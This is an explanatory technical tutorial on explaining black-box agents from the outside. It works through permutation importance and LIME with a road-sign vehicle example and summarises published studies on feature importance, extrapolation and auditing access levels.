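# Explaining black-box agents from the outside: permutation importance, LIME, Shapley values and global surrogates

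## Black-box agents and explanation by changing inputs

A black-box agent is a system that chooses actions one after another and that people study only through its inputs and outputs. It may be a program that plays a board game, the controller of a vehicle, or a language model that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds. Sometimes the owner keeps the internals secret. Often anyone can inspect them, but this doesn't help much because a single output of a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*.

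Model-agnostic methods explain a black-box agent by changing its inputs, recording what happens to its outputs and summarising the pattern, so they apply to any kind of model. Four are in common use. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across many cases, LIME fits a simple model around one decision, Shapley values divide the credit for one output among the inputs, and a global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the whole system.

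According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), LIME and SHAP (a family of methods for computing Shapley values) began as tools for explaining classifiers. A classifier's answer in one case does not affect the next case, but an agent's action partly determines what the agent observes next, which complicates nearly everything below.

### A vehicle at two junctions

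*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of an autonomous vehicle that navigates by road signs, each showing an arrow and the distance to the destination. The first sign reads (right, 10), meaning turn right, with 10 miles to go. Either turn leads to a second junction 2 miles from the goal. After a right turn, the second sign reads (left, 2). The paper specifies only these two signs. The version here adds a sign on the other route, which reads (right, 2) after a left turn. Each turn costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 10, and a wrong turn at the second junction ends the drive.

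The terms used to describe agents usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. An agent's state is what it observes at one moment, and each component of the state is a feature. The vehicle has two features, the arrow and the distance. In a board game, every square can be a feature. A language-model agent reads one long text, so whoever explains it must first decide what counts as a feature, such as a sentence of the instructions, a retrieved document or the output of a tool.

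A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action for every state, or the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s. An episode is one complete run from start to end, here one drive. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The road-sign task has no discounting (γ = 1), so a vehicle that turns right and then left collects a total reward of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 starting from the first junction and 9 starting from the second.

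Visited states are the situations an agent meets when it follows its own policy, π. Beechey and colleagues write $p^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability of meeting state $s$. This distribution depends on π because a different policy would lead to different states. For a vehicle that always turns right and then left, $p^{\pi}$ assigns probability one half to each of (right, 10) and (left, 2), and zero to any other sign.

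Three possible policies use the sign differently. The arrow agent follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The distance agent ignores the arrow and turns right when the sign reads 10 miles and left when it reads 2. The two-condition agent turns right when the sign reads (right, 10) and left otherwise.

| Sign | Arrow agent | Distance agent | Two-condition agent | Where the sign stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
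| (right, 10) | right | right | right | first junction |
| (left, 2) | left | left | left | second junction, after a right turn |
| (right, 2) | right | left | left | second junction, after a left turn |
| (left, 10) | left | right | left | nowhere |

All three agents turn right, then left, and earn 8, so they behave identically in every state they visit. But they would fail in different ways. If rust made the mileage on the signs unreadable, the arrow agent would be unaffected, while the distance agent could not find its way. A good explanation should reveal this difference.

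### Logs, queries and reruns

How much an outsider can learn about an agent depends on what they are allowed to do to it. We can separate three levels of access.

Sometimes only logs of past inputs and outputs are available, and the agent can't be queried. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, worked under this restriction on COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They had its predictions but not the algorithm. Their method takes one defendant, finds the recorded defendants who resemble that person on some chosen features, and tracks how the average prediction changes as the group narrows. Of the eight methods they compare, theirs is the only one that can work without access to the model. In the vehicle example, though, no analysis of logs could tell the three agents apart, because their logs are identical.

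Query access, which is what auditors usually mean by black-box access, lets someone choose inputs and read the outputs. In the road-sign case, two queries are enough to tell the arrow agent from the distance agent. Only the arrow agent turns right when shown (right, 2), and only the distance agent turns right when shown (left, 10). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, and adds that outside assessors of leading AI systems often get no more than this, at the developer's discretion.

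An evaluator can test all four possible signs, but real input spaces are too large to test exhaustively. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives this as a main weakness of black-box testing, because sampling cannot cover these spaces efficiently and the results therefore depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try. Many agents also choose partly at random, so an outsider who sees the chosen action but not its probability has to repeat the query to estimate that probability. If the probability is near one half, a hundred repeats give an estimate accurate only to within about ten percentage points.

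Investigators can go further by restoring the environment to an earlier moment, changing something and rerunning the agent from there to the end. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents shown to a search agent at some step and replays the run from that step, reusing the logged steps before it. Investigators can also change an action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study language-model agents that have failed at simulated back-office work, such as refunding late deliveries. They restore the state just before a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue from there five times.

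A changed ending proves little by itself, since an agent that samples its words may do better on a second try with nothing altered. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo, in which they restore the agent's original action and continue from the same point five times. They credit the new action only with the difference between the two success rates. This kind of replay is easiest in a simulator, because nobody can reset real customers who have already received emails. Their environment is deterministic, and before each intervention their software checks that every earlier observation is reproduced byte for byte.

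Papers use "black-box" and "grey-box" differently, so the labels are a poor guide to which of these things an outsider can do. In *Expanding External Access*, grey-box access means a limited view of the internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), it means having the logs, prompts and records of tool use but not the model's weights. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on language models from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses "black-box agent" for an agent whose training software collects only the text the model received at each step, the action it took and the observation that followed.

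Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the weights and training data, the advisory firm that deployed it can study logs and replay the parts it controls, and a regulator can see only the outputs. In practice, access is even less complete, and an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt. The provider may also update the model after the incident without announcing it, so new queries would reach a different agent from the one that steered the clients.

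### Change, record, summarise

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) find that a range of model-agnostic methods all follow the four stages named in the title. The analyst draws some cases, alters them, obtains the model's outputs for the altered cases and condenses the outputs into a number, a curve or a small model. In permutation importance, the analyst takes a data sample, shuffles one column, runs the model again and compares its error with the error before the shuffle. LIME ends by training a second model, and Scholbeck and colleagues count that training as a form of aggregation.

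These methods don't need access to the model's internals, because they use only a list of inputs and the output the model produced for each. A neural network, a decision tree and a human clerk could all supply such a list. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that this lets developers make the model as complicated as the task requires, because the explanation doesn't depend on the model's form. But two agents that give the same outputs on every input the analyst tries will receive the same explanation, however differently they work inside. For example, an analyst who shows the vehicle only the signs it normally meets will explain the arrow agent and the distance agent identically.

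A single query is enough to find what a given change does to the output, but working backwards from an output to the feature responsible for it is harder. Mase and colleagues give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes. One issue lost her 11,000 votes, but it is a less convincing explanation of the defeat if ten such issues each moved more than 10,000. The methods differ largely in how they share out credit in such cases. Mase and colleagues do not expect a contest between algorithms to settle which definition of importance is best, because there are no known true attributions to score against.

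### What to put in a feature's place

Many explanations hide a feature, such as the distance, to find out what the agent would do without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods rely on some version of this, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarises the effect.

The first choice causes the most difficulty. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the removed feature has to be replaced with something. Zero is the simplest replacement, but on a distance sign it means "you have arrived" rather than "no reading", and the distance agent has no rule for it. Some methods for images paint the removed region grey. Others blur it, which fails to remove large objects such as mountains. A special "unknown" marker works no better if the agent's training never included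 one, as Beechey and colleagues observe, because the agent has not learned to treat it as missing information.

The main alternative is to try many realistic values and average the results. Call the features the agent keeps K and the hidden ones H, so that a state s splits into $s_K$ and $s_H$. Marginal replacement draws the hidden values from the data without regard to the kept ones. For a model f, with X standing for a random case from the data, the output becomes

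$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_K, X_H)\,]$$

For a policy, with the visited states as the data, this is

$$\pi_{\text{marg}}(a \mid s_K) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s')\;\pi(a \mid s_K, s'_H)$$

We keep the known part of the present state, replace the hidden part with that of another visited state s′, and average the resulting probability of the action over all s′.

Conditional replacement draws the hidden values only from cases that agree with the present one on the kept features:

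$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\,]$$

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a \mid s_K) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s'_K = s_K)\;\pi(a \mid s')$$

The two formulas agree if the features are statistically independent. On the road, the features are far from independent, because every visited sign pairs a right arrow with 10 miles or a left arrow with 2 miles. The table gives the probability that each agent turns right at (right, 10) when one feature is hidden.

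| Agent | Distance hidden, marginal | Arrow hidden, marginal | Either hidden, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Distance agent | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Two-condition agent | ½ | ½ | 1 |

If we hide the distance from the distance agent, marginal replacement fills in 10 half the time and 2 the other half. The agent turns right when the value is 10 and left when it is 2. Conditional replacement draws only from visited signs with a right arrow, and the only such sign is (right, 10), so it always puts the 10 back. The three agents therefore get different results under marginal replacement but the same results under conditional replacement.

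Marginal replacement can query the agent on odd inputs. To hide the arrow, it uses (left, 10), a sign that stands nowhere on the map. To hide the distance, it uses (right, 2), a sign that does exist, but on a road these agents never take. With richer data, the combinations become absurd, such as the people Mase and colleagues mention who graduated from high school before they were born. A model's output for such a case may be meaningless, because nothing in its training resembled it. Conditional replacement avoids these absurd cases, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature carries information about one the model does use. Researchers, chiefly those who work on Shapley values, still disagree about which of the two is right.

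### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation covers one output, such as the right turn at the first junction, while a global explanation describes the system's behaviour across a set of cases. Averaging local results over many states often yields a global explanation. In a review of more than 250 papers on reinforcement-learning agents, Saulières adds an intermediate category, explanations of a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment.

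Averaging over an agent's states requires choosing which states to include. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them describes its normal behavior, but a feature that matters in only one state out of a thousand, such as a warning light that triggers an emergency stop, will almost vanish from the global score. Including states the agent never visits brings back the problem of odd inputs, which then affects the whole explanation.

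### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain about an agent, and argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often confused them. Behaviour is the action the agent chooses. The outcome is what follows from acting that way, usually the expected return. A prediction is an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer.

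At the first junction, changing a feature can alter an agent's behaviour without altering its outcome. Suppose someone reverses the arrow there and leaves the later signs alone. The arrow agent turns left, meets the sign (right, 2), turns right and reaches the goal with the usual 8 points. Suppose instead that someone changes the distance to 2 miles and the distance agent arrives. It also turns left and meets (right, 2), but it turns left again because the distance is 2, and it ends the drive with −2, ten points less than it would have scored. In either case, a single query is enough to detect the flipped turn at the first junction, but measuring the effect on the score requires a rerun or a reliable model of the roads.

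Prediction differs from both, because hiding a feature from the person making the estimate does not change the vehicle's route. Someone who knows the arrow agent's habits but cannot see where it is would estimate its remaining return at 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The observer lowers the estimate to 8 after learning that the sign shows 10 miles. The distance affects this prediction even though the arrow agent never uses it.

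## Permutation importance: which inputs the agent relies on

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance suffers when one of its inputs stops carrying information. The analyst

1. runs the model on a set of cases and scores its outputs, for example by counting errors;
2. shuffles the values of one feature across the cases, leaving every other feature in place;
3. runs the model on the altered cases and scores it again;
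4. records the difference between the two scores;
5. repeats the shuffle several times, averages the differences and moves on to the next feature.

After the shuffle, each value of the feature occurs as often as before, but the values no longer match the right answers or the other features. This is marginal replacement applied to a whole data set.

The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so in *Model Interpretation*, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues recommend shuffling many times. The software they describe shuffles five times by default, but they use 100 shuffles in an example about loan applicants. They also recommend using cases the model did not train on, since a model usually scores better on its training data than on new data.

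Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced the method for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random part of the data, and Breiman shuffled each feature's values among the cases the tree had not trained on. One of his forests predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as a forest trained on all 16.

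In his diabetes data, variable 2 ranked as the most important, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so a finished forest may use it heavily even though a new forest could do almost as well without it.

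Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the method to any kind of model and called the result model reliance. Let L be the loss (a measure of error), Y the right answer, $X_j$ the feature under test and $X_{-j}$ all the others. A prime marks a value taken from a different, randomly chosen case. The two errors to compare are

$$e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j})\big), \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j})\big)$$

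and model reliance is either their ratio or their difference:

$$\text{MR}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{MR}_{\text{difference}} = e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$$

A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one. Instead of shuffling once, Fisher and colleagues combine each case with the feature value of every other case. This removes the randomness of the shuffle but takes n(n − 1) queries for n cases, or 39,800 for a log of 200 states.

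### Two scores for an agent

A classifier has right answers to score against, but an agent usually doesn't. One option is to count how often its action changes. If s and s′ are two states drawn independently from the visited states, the action score of feature j is

$$A_j = \Pr\big[\pi(s'_j, s_{-j}) \neq \pi(s_j, s_{-j})\big]$$

This needs only a log of states and permission to query the agent. If the agent chooses partly at random, the analyst should also query the unaltered states twice and subtract the rate at which the agent's two choices differ, much as Canale and Soulis subtract the result of their placebo reruns.

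The other option is to let the agent act with the feature scrambled and see how far its return falls:

$$R_j = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{true inputs}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{feature } j \text{ scrambled}]$$

This return score requires running new episodes, either in a simulator or in a real environment where failure is acceptable. Both scores work better as differences between the permuted and original values than as ratios. The action score measures error against the agent's own original actions, so a deterministic agent's original error is zero and the ratio is undefined. Returns can be zero or negative, which makes their ratios hard to interpret.

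Suppose the vehicle has completed 100 drives and its log contains 200 signs, half of them (right, 10) and half (left, 2). Shuffling the arrows gives about half the rows the opposite arrow, so about 50 signs become (left, 10) and about 50 become (right, 2). The arrow agent changes its action on all of these, about half the log. The distance agent never changes its action. The two-condition agent changes its action only where (right, 10) has become (left, 10), about a quarter of the log, because it turns left at both (left, 2) and (right, 2).

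To compute the return score, we run a new drive and replace the feature at every junction with a value drawn from the log. Replacing it at only one junction would give different numbers. The table shows both scores.

| Agent | Arrow: actions changed | Distance: actions changed | Arrow: points lost | Distance: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent | ½ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Distance agent | 0 | ½ | 0 | 5 |
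| Two-condition agent | ¼ | ¼ | 5 | 2.5 |

When the arrow is random, the arrow agent's first turn does no harm, because both roads lead to a second junction. Its second turn is wrong half the time, which gives it −2 points instead of 8. Its average score therefore falls by 5 points, from 8 to 3.

The two-condition agent has the same action score for both features, but it loses twice as many points when the arrow is scrambled as when the distance is. With either feature scrambled, it turns left at the first junction half the time and arrives at the sign (right, 2), where it should turn right. If the arrow is scrambled, the agent still sees a distance of 2, which makes it turn left whatever the arrow shows, so it always fails. If the distance is scrambled, it sees the true right arrow and, half the time, a false distance of 10. That combination happens to make it turn right and reach the goal.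 The action score counts all changed actions equally, so it does not reflect this difference.

An average over the whole policy also hides which actions a feature affects. Shuffling the arrow changes half of the two-condition agent's right turns but none of its left turns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports a similar limitation in a simulated warehouse and an adversarial game, where permutation gave the features roughly equal importance. The paper recommends feature coverage, a measure that gives separate results for each action.

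All three vehicles earn 8 points, but their action scores for the arrow range from 0 to ½. Fisher and colleagues call a set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input across the set, a range they call model class reliance.

They tried this on COMPAS, the secret algorithm for predicting reoffending, by studying a class of models that reproduce its scores fairly accurately. If at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, the range of reliance across the class must include COMPAS's own. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the main factors in the score. The same approach would reveal little about the vehicle, because its logs are compatible with any reliance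 on the arrow between 0 and ½, and ½ is the most any policy can reach on this log.

### Inputs the agent has never met

Shuffling creates the sign (left, 10), which does not appear on the map. The three example agents have explicit rules for it, but a neural network trained only on the two visited signs would not have learned which way to turn.

Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, later expanded with Zhou) that permutation importance is misleading whenever features depend on one another. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model then has to extrapolate, or answer for inputs far from any data it learned from.

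Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true role. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked those five equally for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks gave that pair a higher importance than the other three, and often higher than a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear regressions, which could extrapolate safely because the true relationship was linear.

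A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$, so the data lie along a diagonal band. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into the two empty corners of the square. A decision tree in the forest can predict there only by averaging training cases from one end of the band or the other, and which end it uses can depend on $x_2$. The forest's predictions therefore change with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks have a different problem in the corners, where networks trained on the same kind of data make widely different predictions.

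Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the process that generated the data, which does not involve $x_2$. But the forest does respond to $x_2$ in those corners, so the score describes the forest correctly, even though it is wrong about the process. For someone explaining an agent, describing the model correctly matters more, and the differences between the three vehicles show up only with unfamiliar signs.

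Still, it matters whether an altered input could occur. The two-condition agent's action score for the distance comes entirely from (right, 2), a real sign, and its score for the arrow comes entirely from (left, 10), which isn't on any sign. The two scores are equal, but as long as the signs are intact, only the reliance on distance could show in the agent's actions on this map. Permutation importance is more informative if the analyst also lists the altered inputs that changed the agent's action.

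Correlation can also make scores too low. According to *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), shuffling one of two closely related features may reduce performance only slightly if the model can get similar information from the other. For example, if a robot has three identical speed sensors and uses the majority reading, shuffling any one sensor changes nothing, so all three score zero even though the robot depends entirely on knowing its speed.

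### Restricted shuffling and retraining

One way to address the extrapolation problem is conditional permutation, which swaps a feature's values only between cases that agree on the other features. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding them back to the predictions.

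This can still create points outside the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, therefore convert each feature's values to positions on a bell curve, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert back. This keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, describes the features.

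In data on Boston house prices, ordinary shuffling of a feature for land zoning raised a regression model's error by about 220, while the restricted shuffle raised it by 0.72. The variance of the prices is 84, so ordinary shuffling of this one column made the model less accurate than predicting the average price for every house. The problem was much milder for the other two models. A neural network had the same leading features under either method, although ordinary shuffling inflated their scores, and a random forest's scores changed little.

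Another reply is to remove the feature, train a new model and compare the two. Hooker and Mentch also try shuffling the feature in the training data before retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. In both versions the models make predictions only for realistic cases. But Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models measures how much the training algorithm needs the feature, not how much either model relies on it. And someone outside the company that built an agent usually can't retrain it.

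On the road-sign task, both remedies give zero for every feature and every agent. Conditional shuffling, like conditional replacement, leaves every sign unchanged, and an agent trained without arrows can learn to steer by distance and still earn 8. The zeros correctly show that neither feature carries information the other lacks. They don't show which feature a particular agent relies on, which the owner of a distance agent needs to know if the road signs are rusting.

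Borgonovo and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in the ten-feature simulation. When the correlation between the first two features rises from 0 to 0.9, the true conditional importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Both features still have a weight of 1 in the formula, as does the third feature, whose importance is 0.176.

A compromise is to shuffle related features together. If we replace the whole sign with another from the log, every test input is realistic, and half of each agent's actions change. This shows that the agents rely on the sign, but it doesn't show which part of it they read.

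### Choosing sensors for a hopping robot

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, used a variant of permutation importance to decide which sensors a robot needs. They worked with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. For each sensor channel in turn, they replaced the readings with random values from the range seen during learning and measured the trained policy's reward. Unlike shuffling, this need not preserve how often each value occurs.

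A policy trained in the usual way can be so sensitive to individual channels that scrambling even an unnecessary one makes the robot fail. Kim and Ha therefore trained a separate policy with input dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training so that the policy learns to work without them. This made the robot worse at hopping. Its average reward was 2685.2 at a dropout rate of 0.01 and 688.2 at 0.3. But the unnecessary channels were harder to identify at the lower rate, so Kim and Ha settled on 0.1.

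The experiment included one input channel already known to be harmful, the robot's horizontal position, which is irrelevant to hopping and slows learning. At a dropout rate of 0.1, scrambling this channel raised the reward from 1051 to 1451, so the test correctly indicated that it should be removed. But at a rate of 0.01, scrambling it cut the reward from 2685 to 983, which made the channel look essential.

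Both results may be accurate, because they describe different policies. Kim and Ha wanted to choose sensors for future robots, so they could train whichever policy gave the clearest answer. Someone explaining an existing agent cannot do this, because a copy trained with dropout may rely on different inputs from the original.

### A policy for treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies permutation importance to a policy that chooses drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients are simulated with a benchmark built from about 17,000 hospital records. The benchmark groups patients' conditions into 716 states and describes each by 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results, organ-failure scores and recent doses. At each step the policy chooses one of 25 combinations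 of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

Gross first computed an optimal policy and trained a neural network to imitate it. Gross then trained the network further with reinforcement learning, while a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. Under the finished policy, 87.51% of patients survive, the highest rate possible in this benchmark. The lowest possible rate is 63.3%. The model is small enough for Gross to calculate such probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from simulated episodes.

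For the permutation test, Gross shuffled one feature at a time across the patient descriptions, measured how much the policy's choice of action changed, and ranked the features separately for each state. The amount of intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours ranked first in 93.4% of states. Every patient passes through at least one of these states, but this adds little information because almost all states qualify.

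The survival results come from a different test, called pruning. Gross set all the network's connections from one input to zero and recalculated the survival rate. The rate fell most when the previous fluid dose was removed. Unlike the permutation test, pruning requires access to the network's weights, so it is not a black-box method. Arithmetically, though, cutting an input's connections is the same as always setting that input to zero. If the network receives raw doses, a zero means "no fluid given" rather than missing information.

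Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Past doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the benchmark. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where they aren't, and we couldn't detect this risk from its perfect survival score.

Both tests show that the policy is very sensitive to the previous dose. They are weaker evidence that it neglects the patient's condition, because they alter one feature at a time and information about the condition is spread over dozens of features. If blood pressure, lactate and organ-failure scores partly duplicate one another, as the robot's three speed sensors did, each could score low alone even if the policy relied heavily on them together. A fairer comparison would shuffle all the clinical features as a block and leave the dose unchanged.

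The dose may also rank high because it helped the network tell states apart. The network imitated an optimal policy that chose actions by state number, without using the 47 features. To copy that policy, the network had to distinguish 716 fixed descriptions, and any feature that separated them well would have helped, whatever its medical meaning. Shuffling the dose produces descriptions outside that set, so some of the changed actions may reflect extrapolation rather than a dosing habit.

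## LIME: a simple model fitted around one decision

Permutation importance gives each feature one score for a whole set of states. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers. They reasoned that even if no simple formula can imitate a complicated model everywhere, one may imitate it well enough near a single input. To explain a decision, the analyst

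1. splits the input into parts that people can understand, such as words, each of which can be on (left as it is) or off (removed or replaced);
2. makes many variants of the input by switching off random sets of parts;
3. queries the model on each variant and records the probability of the original decision;
4. gives each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original;
5. fits a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded probabilities.

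The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. Formally, let x be the original input, z a variant, and z′ the list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of z are on. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, k_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} k_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $g(z') = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z'_j$. For an agent, f(z) is π(a | z), the probability of the action a that it took at x. The kernel $k_x$ sets the weights:

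$$k_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only variants very close to the original get much weight. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses no more than a fixed number of parts, and to infinity if it uses more. Checking every possible set of parts would take too long, so they choose the parts with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen parts by ordinary least squares.

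With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest and about 10 minutes for an image classifier. With the same number of variants per step, explaining every step of a 200-step episode would take a million queries to the agent.

### Words, image patches and table columns

In a text, the parts are words, and switching one off deletes it. In an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching one off turns it grey. The parts need not be the model's own inputs, which may be long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. But the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of patches can't explain that label because no individual patch is responsible for it.

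A text classifier in the LIME paper separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem that couldn't be seen from its accuracy. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME uses a more roundabout procedure for tables, which *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail. LIME divides each numerical column into four boxes, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a variant, it picks a random box for each column, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the box's edges. The column counts as on if the new value lies in the same box as the original.

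For tabular data, a coefficient therefore compares having a value inside a box with having one anywhere outside it. In an example from *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a feature has the value 4 and its box runs from 2 to 7. The coefficient estimates the effect of lying between 2 and 7, so it can't show what a change from 4 to 5 would do.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features, but weaker evidence about the size of the coefficients, which the test did not score.

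### The two-condition agent at the first junction

The two-condition agent turns right only when the sign reads (right, 10). To explain its right turn at the first junction, we treat the arrow and the distance as the two parts, and use marginal replacement for any part that is off.

| Arrow | Distance | Probability of turning right | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 0.875 |
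| kept | hidden | ½ | 0.625 |
| hidden | kept | ½ | 0.625 |
| hidden | hidden | ½ | 0.375 |

In the last row, marginal replacement inserts a complete visited sign, and half of the visited signs read (right, 10). If all four cases have equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.375 plus 0.25 for the arrow plus 0.25 for the distance. This fit is off by 0.125 in every case, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent the agent's need for both conditions together.

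Now add the kernel. If D² is the number of hidden features, the four weights are 1, q, q and q², where $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Both coefficients then equal

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2(1+q)}$$

For a very wide kernel, q is close to 1 and each coefficient is about 0.25. Narrowing the kernel, with nothing else changed, moves q towards 0, so the all-hidden case has less and less effect on the fit and each coefficient approaches 0.5, double its earlier value.

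Neither figure is a mistake. Hiding the arrow lowers the probability of a right turn by ½ if the distance is visible, and by nothing if the distance is already hidden. The narrow kernel reports the first effect, and the wide one averages the two. LIME's usual width is ¾√n for n features, which gives 0.35 here, a mixture that nobody has a particular reason to want. (One special kernel makes the regression return Shapley values.)

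At every kernel width, the arrow agent's coefficients are 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, and the distance agent's are 0 for the arrow and 0.5 for the distance. The width matters only when features interact. LIME can therefore distinguish the three agents, but only with marginal replacement.

The procedure for tables would double the two-condition agent's coefficients again, because "off" there means a different value, whereas marginal replacement sometimes puts the original value back. If we treat the distance as a category, the agent turns right only when both features are on, so each coefficient is 0.5 with equal weights and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows. Coefficients from two versions of LIME are comparable only if both use the same replacement and kernel.

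A coefficient of 0.25 for the arrow means that, in the fitted sum, keeping the arrow instead of replacing it adds 25 percentage points to the probability of a right turn. Reversing the arrow would make the agent turn left every time, so the coefficient is not how often a reversal changes the turn. The coefficient also does not measure any effect on the score, since a changed turn can leave the score the same.

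### What LIME recovers when the model is linear

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME for tables computes in the easiest possible case, where the black box is itself linear, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. They assumed normally distributed samples and no complexity penalty. As the number of queries grows, each coefficient settles on a fixed value. Their formula for that value amounts to

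$$\beta_j = a_j \times (\text{average of } x_j \text{ inside the box} - \text{average of } x_j \text{ outside it})$$

with both averages taken over the kernel-weighted samples. The coefficient is proportional to $a_j$, the true slope, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero. This is the good news in their paper.

The second factor can distort the coefficients because it depends on where the box lies and how wide the kernel is. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignored eight further features. The two slopes are equally steep, yet at a kernel width of 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished because the average of $x_2$ inside its box happened to equal the average outside. A reader of that explanation would conclude that the model ignores $x_2$. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading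 much into the size of the coefficients.

They also proved that the fitted model is usually wrong at the input it explains. All inputs in the same set of boxes have the same on/off description, so g gives them all the same value. For a linear f, that value is f's output at the average point of the boxes, which usually differs from f(x). More queries do not remove this error, because LIME converges to the wrong value.

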